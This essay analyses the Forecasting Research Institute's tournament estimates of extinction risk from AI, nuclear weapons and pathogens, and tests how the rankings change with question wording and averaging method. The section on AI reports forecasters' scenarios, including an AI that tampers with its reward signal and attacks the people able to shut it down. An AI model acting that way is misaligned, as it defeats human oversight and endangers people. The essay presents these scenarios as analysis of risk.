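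AI's lead looks smallest among the people who best predicted what others would say. Hadshar reports medians for the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score (16 people) and the top fifth of AI experts (five people). The 16 superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters and barely above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave nuclear weapons. But the 16 also gave lower estimates for the other risks, so this comparison doesn't show that they rated AI and nuclear weapons as equally likely to cause extinction. The five AI experts' median was 0.24%, also below the median for all superforecasters, though five answers are too few to rely on.

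### How the ratios compare with Ord's

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the study's lead author, said that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. He thought the figures might all be too high or too low, but that it was still important to record how they compared with each other. The ratios between them are accurate only if the figures are all off by about the same factor.

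According to Hadshar's post, FRI concluded that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2050 and 2100 was "roughly an order of magnitude [a factor of ten] larger" than their estimate for nuclear weapons, which was in turn an order of magnitude above their estimate for natural hazards.

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 times the risk from nuclear weapons by 2050 and 5.1 times by 2100. They put the nuclear risk at 7 times the risk from natural hazards by 2050 and 17 times by 2100. An order of magnitude can loosely mean any ratio closer to 10 than to 1 or 100 on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.2 to 32. By that standard, the ratio of AI to nuclear weapons qualifies for 2100 and just misses for 2050, while the ratio of nuclear weapons to natural hazards qualifies for both years. But calling AI's lead an order of magnitude still gives the wrong impression,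 because ten times the nuclear figure for 2100 would be 0.74%, almost double the superforecasters' figure for AI.

Hadshar also writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on these ratios but not on the absolute size of the risks. The next table gives each source's extinction figures as multiples of its figure for nuclear weapons, and includes the 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom for comparison.

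| Risk, relative to nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ord | Sandberg and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.1 | 5.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.14 | 1.8 | 33 | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural hazards | 0.06 | no figure | 0.1 | no figure |
| Natural pathogens | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Ord and the superforecasters agree that nuclear weapons are 10 to 20 times as dangerous as natural hazards. They disagree widely on AI, which Ord thinks is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters thought was five times as dangerous. The superforecasters' ratio of AI to nuclear risk almost exactly matches the one from the 2008 Oxford conference.

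Ord and the superforecasters disagree even more about engineered pathogens. Ord puts the risk from them at 33 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at about seven times the risk from engineered pathogens. Commenters on FRI's announcement noticed this, and one was surprised because estimates from people in effective altruism, the movement where much of the work on extinction risk began, usually rank pathogens higher.

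FRI's statement is nearly the reverse of what the figures show. On nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' 0.074% and Ord's 0.1% are nearly the same in absolute terms. On natural hazards, 0.0043% and 0.01% are within the threefold margin Ord allows for his own estimates. The large differences are on the risks Ord ranks highest. His figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', and his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs.

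Part of the difference must come from Ord's wider definition and later end date, and Hadshar notes that his estimates are not directly comparable with the tournament's. But to explain the whole difference in the AI ratio, the wider definition would have to raise his AI estimate about twenty times as much as his nuclear one. Some increase of that kind is plausible, because people might survive under AI systems they could not remove.

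The same explanation is much less convincing for pathogens. A pandemic and a nuclear war could both leave survivors who never rebuild civilisation, so the wider definition should raise both estimates. It doesn't obviously explain why engineered pathogens go from a seventh of the nuclear risk in the superforecasters' estimates to 33 times it in Ord's. Here Ord and the superforecasters disagreed about the risks themselves.

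The domain experts ranked the risks in the same order as Ord: AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and natural pathogens. Like him, they put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pathogens. But the second place of engineered pathogens depends on the estimates of the seven biorisk experts, so the match supports Ord's ranking less than it seems to. The nuclear experts were also more pessimistic than Ord about nuclear weapons. They put the risk of extinction alone at 0.55%, more than five times his estimate for nuclear existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

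### Money and researchers

FRI also asked participants how they would share out resources between the risks. Each participant divided the money among all of them, so these answers do not have the problem of the domain-expert column. FRI put three questions to them before the tournament and repeated them in the postmortem survey, which fewer people answered:

- How would you divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk?
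- How would you divide the time of 100 new researchers, all of them generalists who could work well in many fields?
- Suppose that no government, institution or private donor currently spends anything on avoiding catastrophic risks. How would you divide $50 billion?

Two groups, three questions and two surveys produced 12 results, and AI received the largest share in 11 of them. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, in which nuclear weapons came first and AI second.

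The superforecasters gave AI the largest share of the extra money even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. The first two questions are about adding to what the world already spends, and a forecaster who believes that governments have long worked to prevent nuclear war may expect another dollar to do more good on AI. The $50 billion question excludes existing spending. AI's share was smaller there than on the other two questions, in both groups and both surveys, which fits this explanation.

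The wording may also have contributed, because the $10,000 question was about existential risk and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. Superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction and nuclear weapons first for catastrophe, so some of them may have been answering the question as FRI wrote it. The surveys cannot separate the two explanations, because the amount of existing spending and the kind of risk both changed between the two questions.

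Neither explanation accounts for the change between the two surveys. When asked the same question before the tournament, the superforecasters too had given AI the largest share of the $50 billion. They may have moved money towards nuclear weapons because of what they read and argued about over four months, or those who favoured AI may have dropped out before the second survey. The superforecasters who answered the second survey had a lower median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI than the full group, as one would expect if some of the more worried people had left.

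Spending also depends on more than a risk's probability. Hadshar gives the example of a risk that nobody can reduce, where money would be wasted however large the risk was. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at less than 0.5% and still gave it the largest share of the extra money and researchers. They apparently thought the danger was small but the world was doing too little about it.

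## The forecasters' reasons for putting AI first for extinction

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%, yet they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. These answers are consistent if an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear one to lead to extinction. Dividing a group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of that likelihood for each risk.

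| Extinction median as a share of the catastrophe median, to 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Natural hazards | 9% | no figure |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 1.2% |

By the superforecasters' estimates, about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54, one engineered pandemic in 80 and one natural pandemic in more than 500. They considered an AI catastrophe about half as likely as a nuclear one but nearly ten times as likely to end in extinction, so their estimate of extinction risk was about five times as high for AI. If their other estimates stayed the same, AI would still rank first as long as more than 3.5% of AI catastrophes ended in extinction.

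The domain experts' order depends much less on this step, because they already rated an AI catastrophe more likely than a nuclear one, at 12% against 8%. If an AI catastrophe were no more likely to cause extinction than the nuclear experts thought a nuclear one would be, the AI experts' extinction figure would fall from 3% to about 0.8%. That is still above the nuclear experts' 0.55% but slightly below the biorisk experts' 1% for engineered pathogens. Arguments about who would survive therefore matter most for the superforecasters' ranking.

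### The limits of these ratios

A ratio of medians can differ from what anyone in the group believes. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% for catastrophe and 0.5% for extinction, a second gives 2% and 0.02%, and a third gives 10% and 0.1%. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, so the ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 5%. But the first forecaster thinks half of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the other two think 1% would.

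For a single forecaster, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk is a real conditional probability, because extinction by 2100 would practically have to include a catastrophe. FRI counted a slow decline as extinction, so in principle humanity could die out without ever losing a tenth of its people in five years. But to fall from 8 billion to 5,000 in 78 years, the population would have to shrink by about 60% every five years on average.

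The date matters too. These are the same ratios for each of the three forecast periods:

| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (superforecasters) | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Natural hazards (superforecasters) | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| AI (AI experts) | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons (nuclear experts) | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |

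The growth in AI's share makes sense, since AI systems will presumably be more capable in 2090 than in 2030. But the superforecasters' nuclear share also grew about ninefold, and it is hard to see why a war that kills a tenth of humanity should be so much more likely to kill the rest if it happens later. Perhaps people wrote down token figures for near-term extinction, which would inflate the growth for AI as well. At every date, though, the superforecasters' share for AI was between five and ten times their share for nuclear weapons.

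The teams' rationales contain arguments that might explain these numbers. Hadshar quotes the arguments about AI at length, while the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Williams summarise those about nuclear weapons and biology. FRI warns that the arguments do not represent a consensus, even within a single team.

### Nuclear weapons

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, since the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as separate events. Others left out the Second World War because they thought it too exceptional, which again gave zero.

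Some forecasters used the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk of events that have never happened. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the rule puts its true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 77 years, that limit is just under 4% a year, which excludes very little, since a catastrophe before 2100 would be almost certain at 4% a year. The superforecasters' 4% for the whole period is about 1 in 1,900 a year, roughly 1/75 of the limit, so most of their confidence must have come from something other than the absence of past catastrophes. One team remarked that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

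Many forecasters tried to learn more from the historical record by looking at near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarms of the Cold War. Some listed the incidents and estimated the probability that each would have ended in war. The result depends heavily on that probability. Ten incidents with a 1% chance each would make a war about 10% likely over the period, while a 5% chance each would make it about 40% likely. Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as a near miss, and some incidents may still be secret. Those with higher forecasts tended to put more weight on the near misses and on how badly leaders had behaved before them.

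The tournament ended eight months into the war in Ukraine, and the scenario that teams mentioned most often was Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat there or a threat to Vladimir Putin's rule. Some thought this risk, together with tension between China and the United States, made the early 2020s unusually dangerous. Others suspected recency bias, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever is in the news, and spread the risk evenly over the years.

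All these arguments concern how likely a nuclear war is, and they help to explain why nuclear weapons came first for catastrophe. They have little bearing on whether anyone would be left afterwards. The forecasts for 2030 make it possible to follow the steps separately. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event by then at 4%, the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and the chance of extinction at 0.001%. So they thought that about one such attack in eight would grow into a catastrophe, but only one catastrophe in 500 would end the species. (Far fewer of them answered the question about a single attack, so the first of these ratios is less reliable.)

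The doubt about the last step was mostly about nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody has been able to test the models, and teams questioned whether soot from volcanoes is a good guide to soot from burning cities. Results also vary with the number, type, location and season of the explosions. A few forecasters distrusted the research because many of its authors had campaigned for arms control, although one team admitted that the researchers might have become campaigners because their results were frightening.

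Even a severe nuclear winter would have to reach everyone to cause extinction. Forecasters expected a war between great powers to mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and thought people on the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands were unlikely targets. One team listed New Zealand, Madagascar and the highlands of Papua New Guinea as places that might be spared and that depend relatively little on the rest of the world. Another thought extinction would require a nuclear power to try to kill everyone, including people in neutral countries, and succeed.

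*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, an essay written outside the tournament, reaches a similar view by considering how survivors would live. It argues that after a disaster with temporary effects on the climate, people would need unconventional ways of producing food for at most a decade and could then return to ordinary farming. Its author expects fallout to raise the death toll, but not to kill everyone or lower fertility enough to threaten extinction. The essay rates extinction as fairly unlikely to follow directly even if 99.99% of people died, which would leave about 800,000 people, 160 times the tournament's limit for extinction.

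The nuclear experts' catastrophe forecast was only twice the superforecasters', but their extinction forecast was 6.9% of their catastrophe forecast, compared with 1.9% for the superforecasters. FRI suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. The ratios are consistent with this, but the number of survivors would also depend on other factors that teams raised, including whether commanders would target cities and how well people could adapt to the cold.

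### Pathogens

Nobody wrote down reasons for the forecasts of extinction by disease, because FRI kept those questions out of the debate. The nearest evidence is what the teams wrote on narrower questions about epidemics, biological weapons and laboratory escapes, and a few remarks about disease in the rationales on AI.

Natural epidemics, unlike nuclear war, have a long record. According to Williams, most teams put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%, though estimates ran from 0.1% to 0.5%. At those most common rates, the chance of such an epidemic by 2100 is 20% to 24%. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, about a sixth of that, and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%, so both groups had cut the historical rate heavily.

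Their main reason was that vaccines, antibiotics, better general health and systems for spotting outbreaks should all prevent a disease from killing as many people as it once did. Teams also named changes that increase the danger, such as faster travel, ageing populations, a warming climate and new patterns of land use, but they often did not say how these compared with the improvements.

One team pointed out that many of the worst past epidemics struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. Because the world is now so connected, a disaster on that scale would need a pathogen that is new to everyone. That makes a catastrophe less likely, but extinction also depends on the isolated peoples whom several teams counted on as survivors. They are the people least likely to have immunity to common diseases, so they would be safe only as long as nobody carried the pathogen to them.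 Another team, writing about AI, argued that a single uncontacted tribe that stayed isolated could bring humanity through the worst imaginable biological weapon.

For biological weapons, most teams counted only confirmed attacks, so their base rate was zero on most questions. The exception was a state killing at least 1,000 people, for which they could cite Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War. Many forecasters could not see why a government would choose a disease, which it cannot aim at its enemies, when it already has bombs that it can aim. Some replied that indiscriminate killing might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons that wanted a deterrent, or to a group that wanted to kill everybody. Genetic targeting or immunisation might also let an attacker spare its own side.

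Teams generally expected technology to let more people build dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought that attacking would become easier than defending. They disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is both very deadly and very contagious. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a share about seven times that of natural ones, perhaps because a group could use an engineered pathogen to try to kill everyone, whereas nobody directs an ordinary epidemic. This explanation is a guess, since they gave no reasons for the difference.

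The experts' 33% for engineered pathogens is harder to explain from the debate. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the median forecasts for the number of biological weapons attacks by 2050 that kill more than 100,000 people. The biorisk experts' median was zero both for attacks by states and for attacks by other groups, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 for states and 0.038 for other groups. The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 0.68. The experts expected fewer large attacks than the superforecasters and no more escapes, but gave extinction a hundred times the probability.

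The contradiction may arise partly because the extinction question ran fifty years longer and partly because only seven experts answered it. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for the separate routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions did not cover. Nothing in the open debate supports the idea that one in three engineered catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

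### Artificial intelligence

The rationales on AI contain more arguments against extinction than one would expect, given that forecasters ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk. One team wrote, "It would be extremely difficult to kill everyone," and Hadshar quotes several others making the same point. Forecasters argued that people live all over the planet and adapt well to new conditions, and one team mentioned the two million inhabitants of the Sahara.

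Several teams argued that an AI would have no reason to make the effort to exterminate remote tribes. One compared the tribes to raccoons, which pose no threat to an AI. Another doubted that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would search every jungle village for raw material. The same team thought an AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would not regard such villages as dangerous.

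Other forecasters expected people to fight back. An AI would probably need control of mines, chip factories and robot production before it could exterminate humanity, and one team thought the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India and others would attack while it was still gaining that control. AI might also strengthen the defence, for example by speeding up the design of countermeasures to a pathogen, although producing vaccines for everyone would still take time.

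An AI expert on one team described a system that has learned to maximise a reward signal and finds it easier to tamper with the signal than to do the task. The system could foresee that people who noticed would want to correct it or shut it down, and the only sure way to protect its reward would be to stop them. This gives an AI a motive to attack anyone able to shut it down, which is a reason to expect a catastrophe. But it doesn't explain why the AI would attack people who couldn't shut it down, such as fishermen on a remote island.

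Some teams described ways an AI could kill those fishermen without looking for them. It might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or convert the Earth's matter into more computing power. Several AI systems might also fight one another for control of the future and wipe out humanity as a by-product. In all these cases, the AI changes conditions that everyone depends on, including people who live far from cities.

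Teams also mentioned known dangers that an AI could use, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. One team described a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and starts a nuclear war to prove what it can do. Another team doubted the pathogen scenario, because designing a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and might require the cooperation of the people the pathogen was meant to kill.

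If an AI relied on these weapons, much the same people would survive as after an ordinary nuclear war or pandemic. Suppose 2% of the AI catastrophes that involve only known weapons end in extinction, which is close to the superforecasters' share for nuclear weapons. For 18% of all AI catastrophes to end in extinction, about one in six would have to involve something beyond known weapons, even if all of those killed everyone.

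One team argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could overcome the difficulty of killing everyone by developing technologies that nobody has yet thought of. Forecasters who held this view often also expected AI systems to improve themselves rapidly, each version designing a better one, until they far surpassed human abilities. Self-replicating nanobots were one suggested technology, though another team asked how an AI would manufacture enough of them.

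The remaining arguments concern whether AI would become dangerous at all. The teams disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive and how much control people would give it. Some thought nobody would give an AI authority over nuclear weapons, because its speed would bring little benefit and misread sensor data could be disastrous. Others expected armies to do so in order to respond faster to a suspected attack, and businesses to give AI control of other vital systems for efficiency.

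Forecasters with low estimates also trusted regulation, built-in safeguards and a growing field of safety research. Their opponents replied that safety research was falling behind, citing a Hypermind contest in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one related to safety. They also mentioned companies' need for profit and the possibility that a single careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster. These arguments could raise or lower the catastrophe and extinction forecasts together, so they affect AI's place in both lists but do little to explain the 18%.

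### Which arguments support the order

The argument that people in remote places would survive explains well why all the extinction forecasts were low. Teams used it against nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI, and anyone who accepts it should lower all three forecasts. Explaining why AI ranks first requires a reason to think AI would endanger those survivors more than a war or a disease would.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the participants put AI first "maybe because it can deliberately hunt down survivors". Unlike radiation or a virus, an AI might look for people. But in the rationales that Hadshar quotes, forecasters mainly mention such a hunt as a reason for low forecasts, arguing that it would take a lot of resources and be pointless, so an AI would probably not bother. The forecasters with higher estimates relied more on scenarios in which the AI ruins the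 environment for everyone, and on technologies that nobody can yet describe. Some forecasters may have thought of a deliberate hunt but left it out of their team's page, so Alexander could still be right about them.

Astral Codex Ten's account of the AI catastrophes that don't end in extinction is better supported. If 18% of AI catastrophes end in extinction, 82% leave survivors, and Alexander lists three ways that could happen. People might win a war against the AI. The AI might cause a disaster without going on to kill everyone, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Or it might defeat humanity and let people live. The first two resemble catastrophes that the teams discussed under other headings. The third matches one team's view that an AI would rather control people than destroy them, because it could use them as a resource.

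The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the top fifth by reciprocal score, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1.82%, close to the 2.13% for superforecasters as a whole. But they thought extinction was much less likely to follow. Their median for AI extinction was 0.088%, which implies about a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. That is not far above 3.5%, the point at which AI would lose first place if the full group's other figures held. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI's lead depends on how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction, and skilled forecasters' estimates of that differ by a factor of three or four.

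The argument from unknown technology is probably the most important reply to the objection that someone would survive, because only it answers every version of that objection. It is also the hardest to check. Forecasters can estimate how many warheads exist, how far fallout travels and which countries would be targets, and these limits lower their estimates of nuclear extinction risk. They know of no such limits on what a future AI could build. Some of AI's lead may therefore reflect how little anyone knows about it.

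That is a legitimate reason for a higher estimate, since a wide range of possibilities includes more extreme ones, but the superforecasters do not seem to have applied it equally to AI and biology. Biology will also produce techniques nobody has thought of yet, and the teams expected it to put dangerous pathogens within more people's reach. Yet the superforecasters thought that only 1.3% of engineered catastrophes would end in extinction. They may have reasoned that any pathogen, however cleverly designed, has to travel from one host to another, while an AI could change the air. FRI kept the question out of the debate, so no team had to defend treating the two risks differently.

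## Whether the order survives other wordings and averages

FRI published the results in July 2023, and readers soon asked how much the estimates depended on how FRI had worded its questions and averaged the answers. Some of their checks changed the estimates greatly, which matters for deciding how worried to be, but the ranking changes only if a check affects one hazard much more than another. The superforecasters thought AI was 5.1 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. To reverse that order, a new method would have to divide their AI estimate by more than 5.1 times the number it divided their nuclear estimate by.

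### Odds instead of percentages

The largest change came from FRI's survey of 912 college graduates, about 480 of whom answered the questions on nuclear weapons. When FRI asked for percentages, the graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

FRI then questioned people from the same sample again in a different format. It showed them ten probabilities written as odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100, and by a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

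A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement called this strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number or scale one has just seen. A person who sees a percent sign may think only of numbers from 1 to 99. The graduates' answers about nuclear weapons fit that idea, and many of them may have written 1% to mean "almost impossible". Their median for nuclear extinction was 1% by both 2030 and 2050, although the later date adds twenty years of risk. They also rated nuclear extinction a fifth as likely as nuclear catastrophe (2% against 10%), while the superforecasters rated it about a fiftieth as likely.

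However, the follow-up changed both the format and the examples. Another commenter suspected that the list of very rare events had more effect than the switch to odds. FRI could separate the two effects by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds for everyday risks only, such as the 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident.

AI made up 40% of the graduates' estimate of total extinction risk when they answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, so its share changed little even though the estimates were far lower in odds. This is weak evidence about the ranking, because the total includes AI risk and the two would tend to fall together. Neither figure covers nuclear weapons.

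An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, wrote that the team had thought a lot about framing when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this effect, and that its size surprised them. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but FRI had tested the odds format only on the public. The first commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be very large, and gave a hypothetical in which the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The superforecasters' figure for AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' about 1 in 330,000, so the superforecasters would be the more worried group.

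Even so, the superforecasters' ranking would stay the same if all their estimates fell a thousandfold. The domain experts' ranking could change more easily, because different people supplied each figure. If asking for odds reduced the AI experts' 3% by a factor ten times larger than it reduced the nuclear experts' 0.55%, nuclear weapons would rank above AI.

### How the public ranks the risks

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the graduates' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 2% for both nuclear weapons and AI. For 2030 they put nuclear weapons far ahead, at 1% against 0.001% for AI.

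Nuclear weapons rank clearly ahead of AI in surveys that do not ask for probabilities. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that nuclear war would end the human race, and 44% said the same of AI. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It concluded that the public worries much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. In a survey from the previous year, where respondents picked one cause from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

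These questions partly measure which danger comes to mind, and someone who names nuclear war may think of it as the end of civilisation without considering whether a few thousand people would survive. The YouGov question also had no end date. The answers are therefore poor evidence about the risks, but they suggest that the people who rank AI first are those who have spent time on the subject, and that the public's ranking, unlike the superforecasters' so far, changes with the wording.

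### Medians, means and zeros

On pp. 20–22 of its working paper, FRI explains why it reports medians. Medians are usually preferred because a few extreme answers can dominate a mean but have little effect on a median. In the tournament's raw data, the highest estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 works out at about 92%, and the lowest above zero at about 1 in 100 billion.

Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, recalculated the averages from those data. He pooled the forecasts of superforecasters and experts, converted each into a yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, and compared several ways of combining them. One was the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, which averages their orders of magnitude. The ordinary mean of 0.01% and 1% is about 0.5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%.

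| Extinction risk per year, per million | All causes | AI | Nuclear weapons | Natural hazards | AI as a multiple of nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| Geometric mean | 136 | 55 | 9.4 | 0.47 | 5.8 |
| Median | 287 | 129 | 12.8 | 0.64 | 10 |
| Mean | 1,650 | 1,200 | 208 | 84 | 5.8 |
| 95th percentile | 8,570 | 5,930 | 517 | 129 | 11.5 |

The mean, geometric mean and median all rank AI first, nuclear weapons second and natural hazards third, but they give very different probabilities. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean for both AI and nuclear weapons, so by either average AI is 5.8 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The median for AI is ten times the median for nuclear weapons, a larger multiple than among the superforecasters alone. The pool includes many AI specialists, who probably gave nuclear weapons low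 estimates.

Single answers affect the means a great deal. One participant gave natural hazards a 50% chance of ending humanity by 2100, and that answer accounts for about 70% of the mean for natural hazards. A participant, perhaps the same one, gave nuclear weapons 50%, which accounts for 28% of the nuclear mean. The highest AI answer accounts for 17% of the AI mean. Without those three answers, AI's mean would be nearly seven times the nuclear mean, and natural hazards would still be last.

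The order changes only at the 5th percentile, where the nuclear estimate is 7.4 times the AI estimate. Participants disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The 95th percentile estimate was 489,000 times the 5th for AI, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear weapons. The most sceptical forecasters may have considered extinction by AI almost impossible, but even they had to allow for nuclear warheads, which already exist.

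This exception depends on how Grilo treated answers of exactly zero. He excluded them because he thought nobody could be infinitely sure that humanity will survive, though he supposed the forecasters only meant an astronomically small chance. Seven of the 163 answers for AI and ten of the 161 for nuclear weapons were zero, and most came from superforecasters. If the zeros are included, the 5th percentile is the ninth-lowest answer on both lists, which is zero for nuclear weapons and slightly above zero for AI, so AI leads again. A single zero also makes a geometric mean zero, so that calculation requires either excluding the zeros or replacing them with a tiny number. Excluding them did not create AI's lead, since it removed more nuclear answers than AI answers.

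The forecaster at the 5th percentile for AI may also be a different person from the one at the 5th percentile for nuclear weapons, so Grilo's averages do not show how many people ranked AI above nuclear weapons in their own forecasts. His reanalysis supports AI's first place, but he had no data on pathogens, so it can't settle whether nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens come second.

Grilo analysed only extinction, and in his data the choice of average alone changed AI's lead over nuclear weapons by a factor of 1.7. For catastrophe, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI by a factor of 1.9. A shift of 1.7 times in AI's favour would leave the two almost level, so the superforecasters' order is less secure for catastrophe than for extinction.

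### Why the separate risks do not add up to the total

The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 from the five named risks add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from all causes. The remaining 0.53 points are more than they gave AI, so if a single unnamed hazard accounted for all of it, that hazard would rank first.

Most of the gap may come from using medians. For example, three forecasters might each give a different hazard 3% and the other two 0.1%. Each would put the total at 3.2%, so the median total would also be 3.2%. But the median for every hazard would be 0.1%, and those three medians add up to only 0.3%, even though each forecaster's numbers are consistent.

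Means don't have this problem, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means. In Grilo's pooled data, the medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural hazards add up to about half the median for all causes, but their means add up to 90% of the mean for all causes, leaving a tenth for pathogens and everything else. The means add only approximately here, because slightly different numbers of people answered each question and Grilo removed the zeros separately for each one. The remaining tenth is also weak evidence, because a few pessimists strongly affect the means.

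Some of the gap may be real, since the Forecasting Research Institute's list left out man-made climate change, nanotechnology and dangers nobody has identified. Ord assigned about a third of his total to unforeseen risks and his mixed group of other dangers combined. Some superforecasters may also have written 1% because it is a round number. The institute took the pathogen figures from the smaller postmortem survey, but this makes little difference, because the sum would be only 0.58% even if the superforecasters' two pathogen estimates were ten times as high.

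The domain experts' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons and both kinds of pathogen add up to 4.56%, compared with their estimate of 6% for all causes. Their medians for catastrophe add up to about 24%, which is more than their 20% estimate for all causes. This is partly because each specialist group rated its own subject, and several of those groups gave it higher estimates than other people did. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe add up to 8%, compared with their total of 9%.

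AI's share of the total therefore depends on who is asked and how the answers are combined:

| Estimates of extinction by 2100 | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, medians | 38% |
| Domain experts, medians | 50% |
| College graduates, medians in percentages | 40% |
| College graduates, medians in odds | 50% |
| All participants, geometric means | 40% |
| All participants, medians | 45% |
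| All participants, means | 73% |

AI's share of the extinction risk forecast by superforecasters rises to 81% if one divides by the sum of the named risks instead of their stated total. Whether AI made up most of the risk in their forecasts therefore depends on which total is used. AI was the largest risk they named, but it accounted for less than half of their stated total.

### Disasters that fit two headings

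An AI could start a nuclear war or release a pathogen, and forecasters had to decide where to count such a disaster. FRI's nuclear question applies no matter who fires the weapon, so it would include a war that an AI started. A forecaster could reasonably have counted the same war under AI as well. FRI lists the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk among the uncertainties participants raised.

Suppose the superforecasters had counted such wars only under AI, and someone now moved them to nuclear weapons. If f is the share of AI extinction risk that runs through nuclear war, their 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons become equal when

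0.38(1 − f) = 0.074 + 0.38f

which gives f = 0.40. So 40% of all AI extinctions would have to happen through nuclear war before nuclear weapons took first place. If the superforecasters had already counted these wars under both headings, one would only need to remove them from AI, and the share would have to be 81%. Both figures seem too high, because the teams' doubts that a nuclear war would kill everyone apply whoever starts it. Moving disasters the other way, from nuclear weapons to AI, would only lengthen AI's lead for extinction.

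Counting nuclear catastrophes started by AI as AI catastrophes could change the order of the catastrophe forecasts. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons 4% and AI 2.13%, so moving 0.94 points from nuclear weapons to AI would make the two equal. For that to happen, AI would have to start a little under a quarter of the nuclear catastrophes that forecasters had in mind. The rationales, which mention Russia and Ukraine most often, do not suggest that they expected so many.

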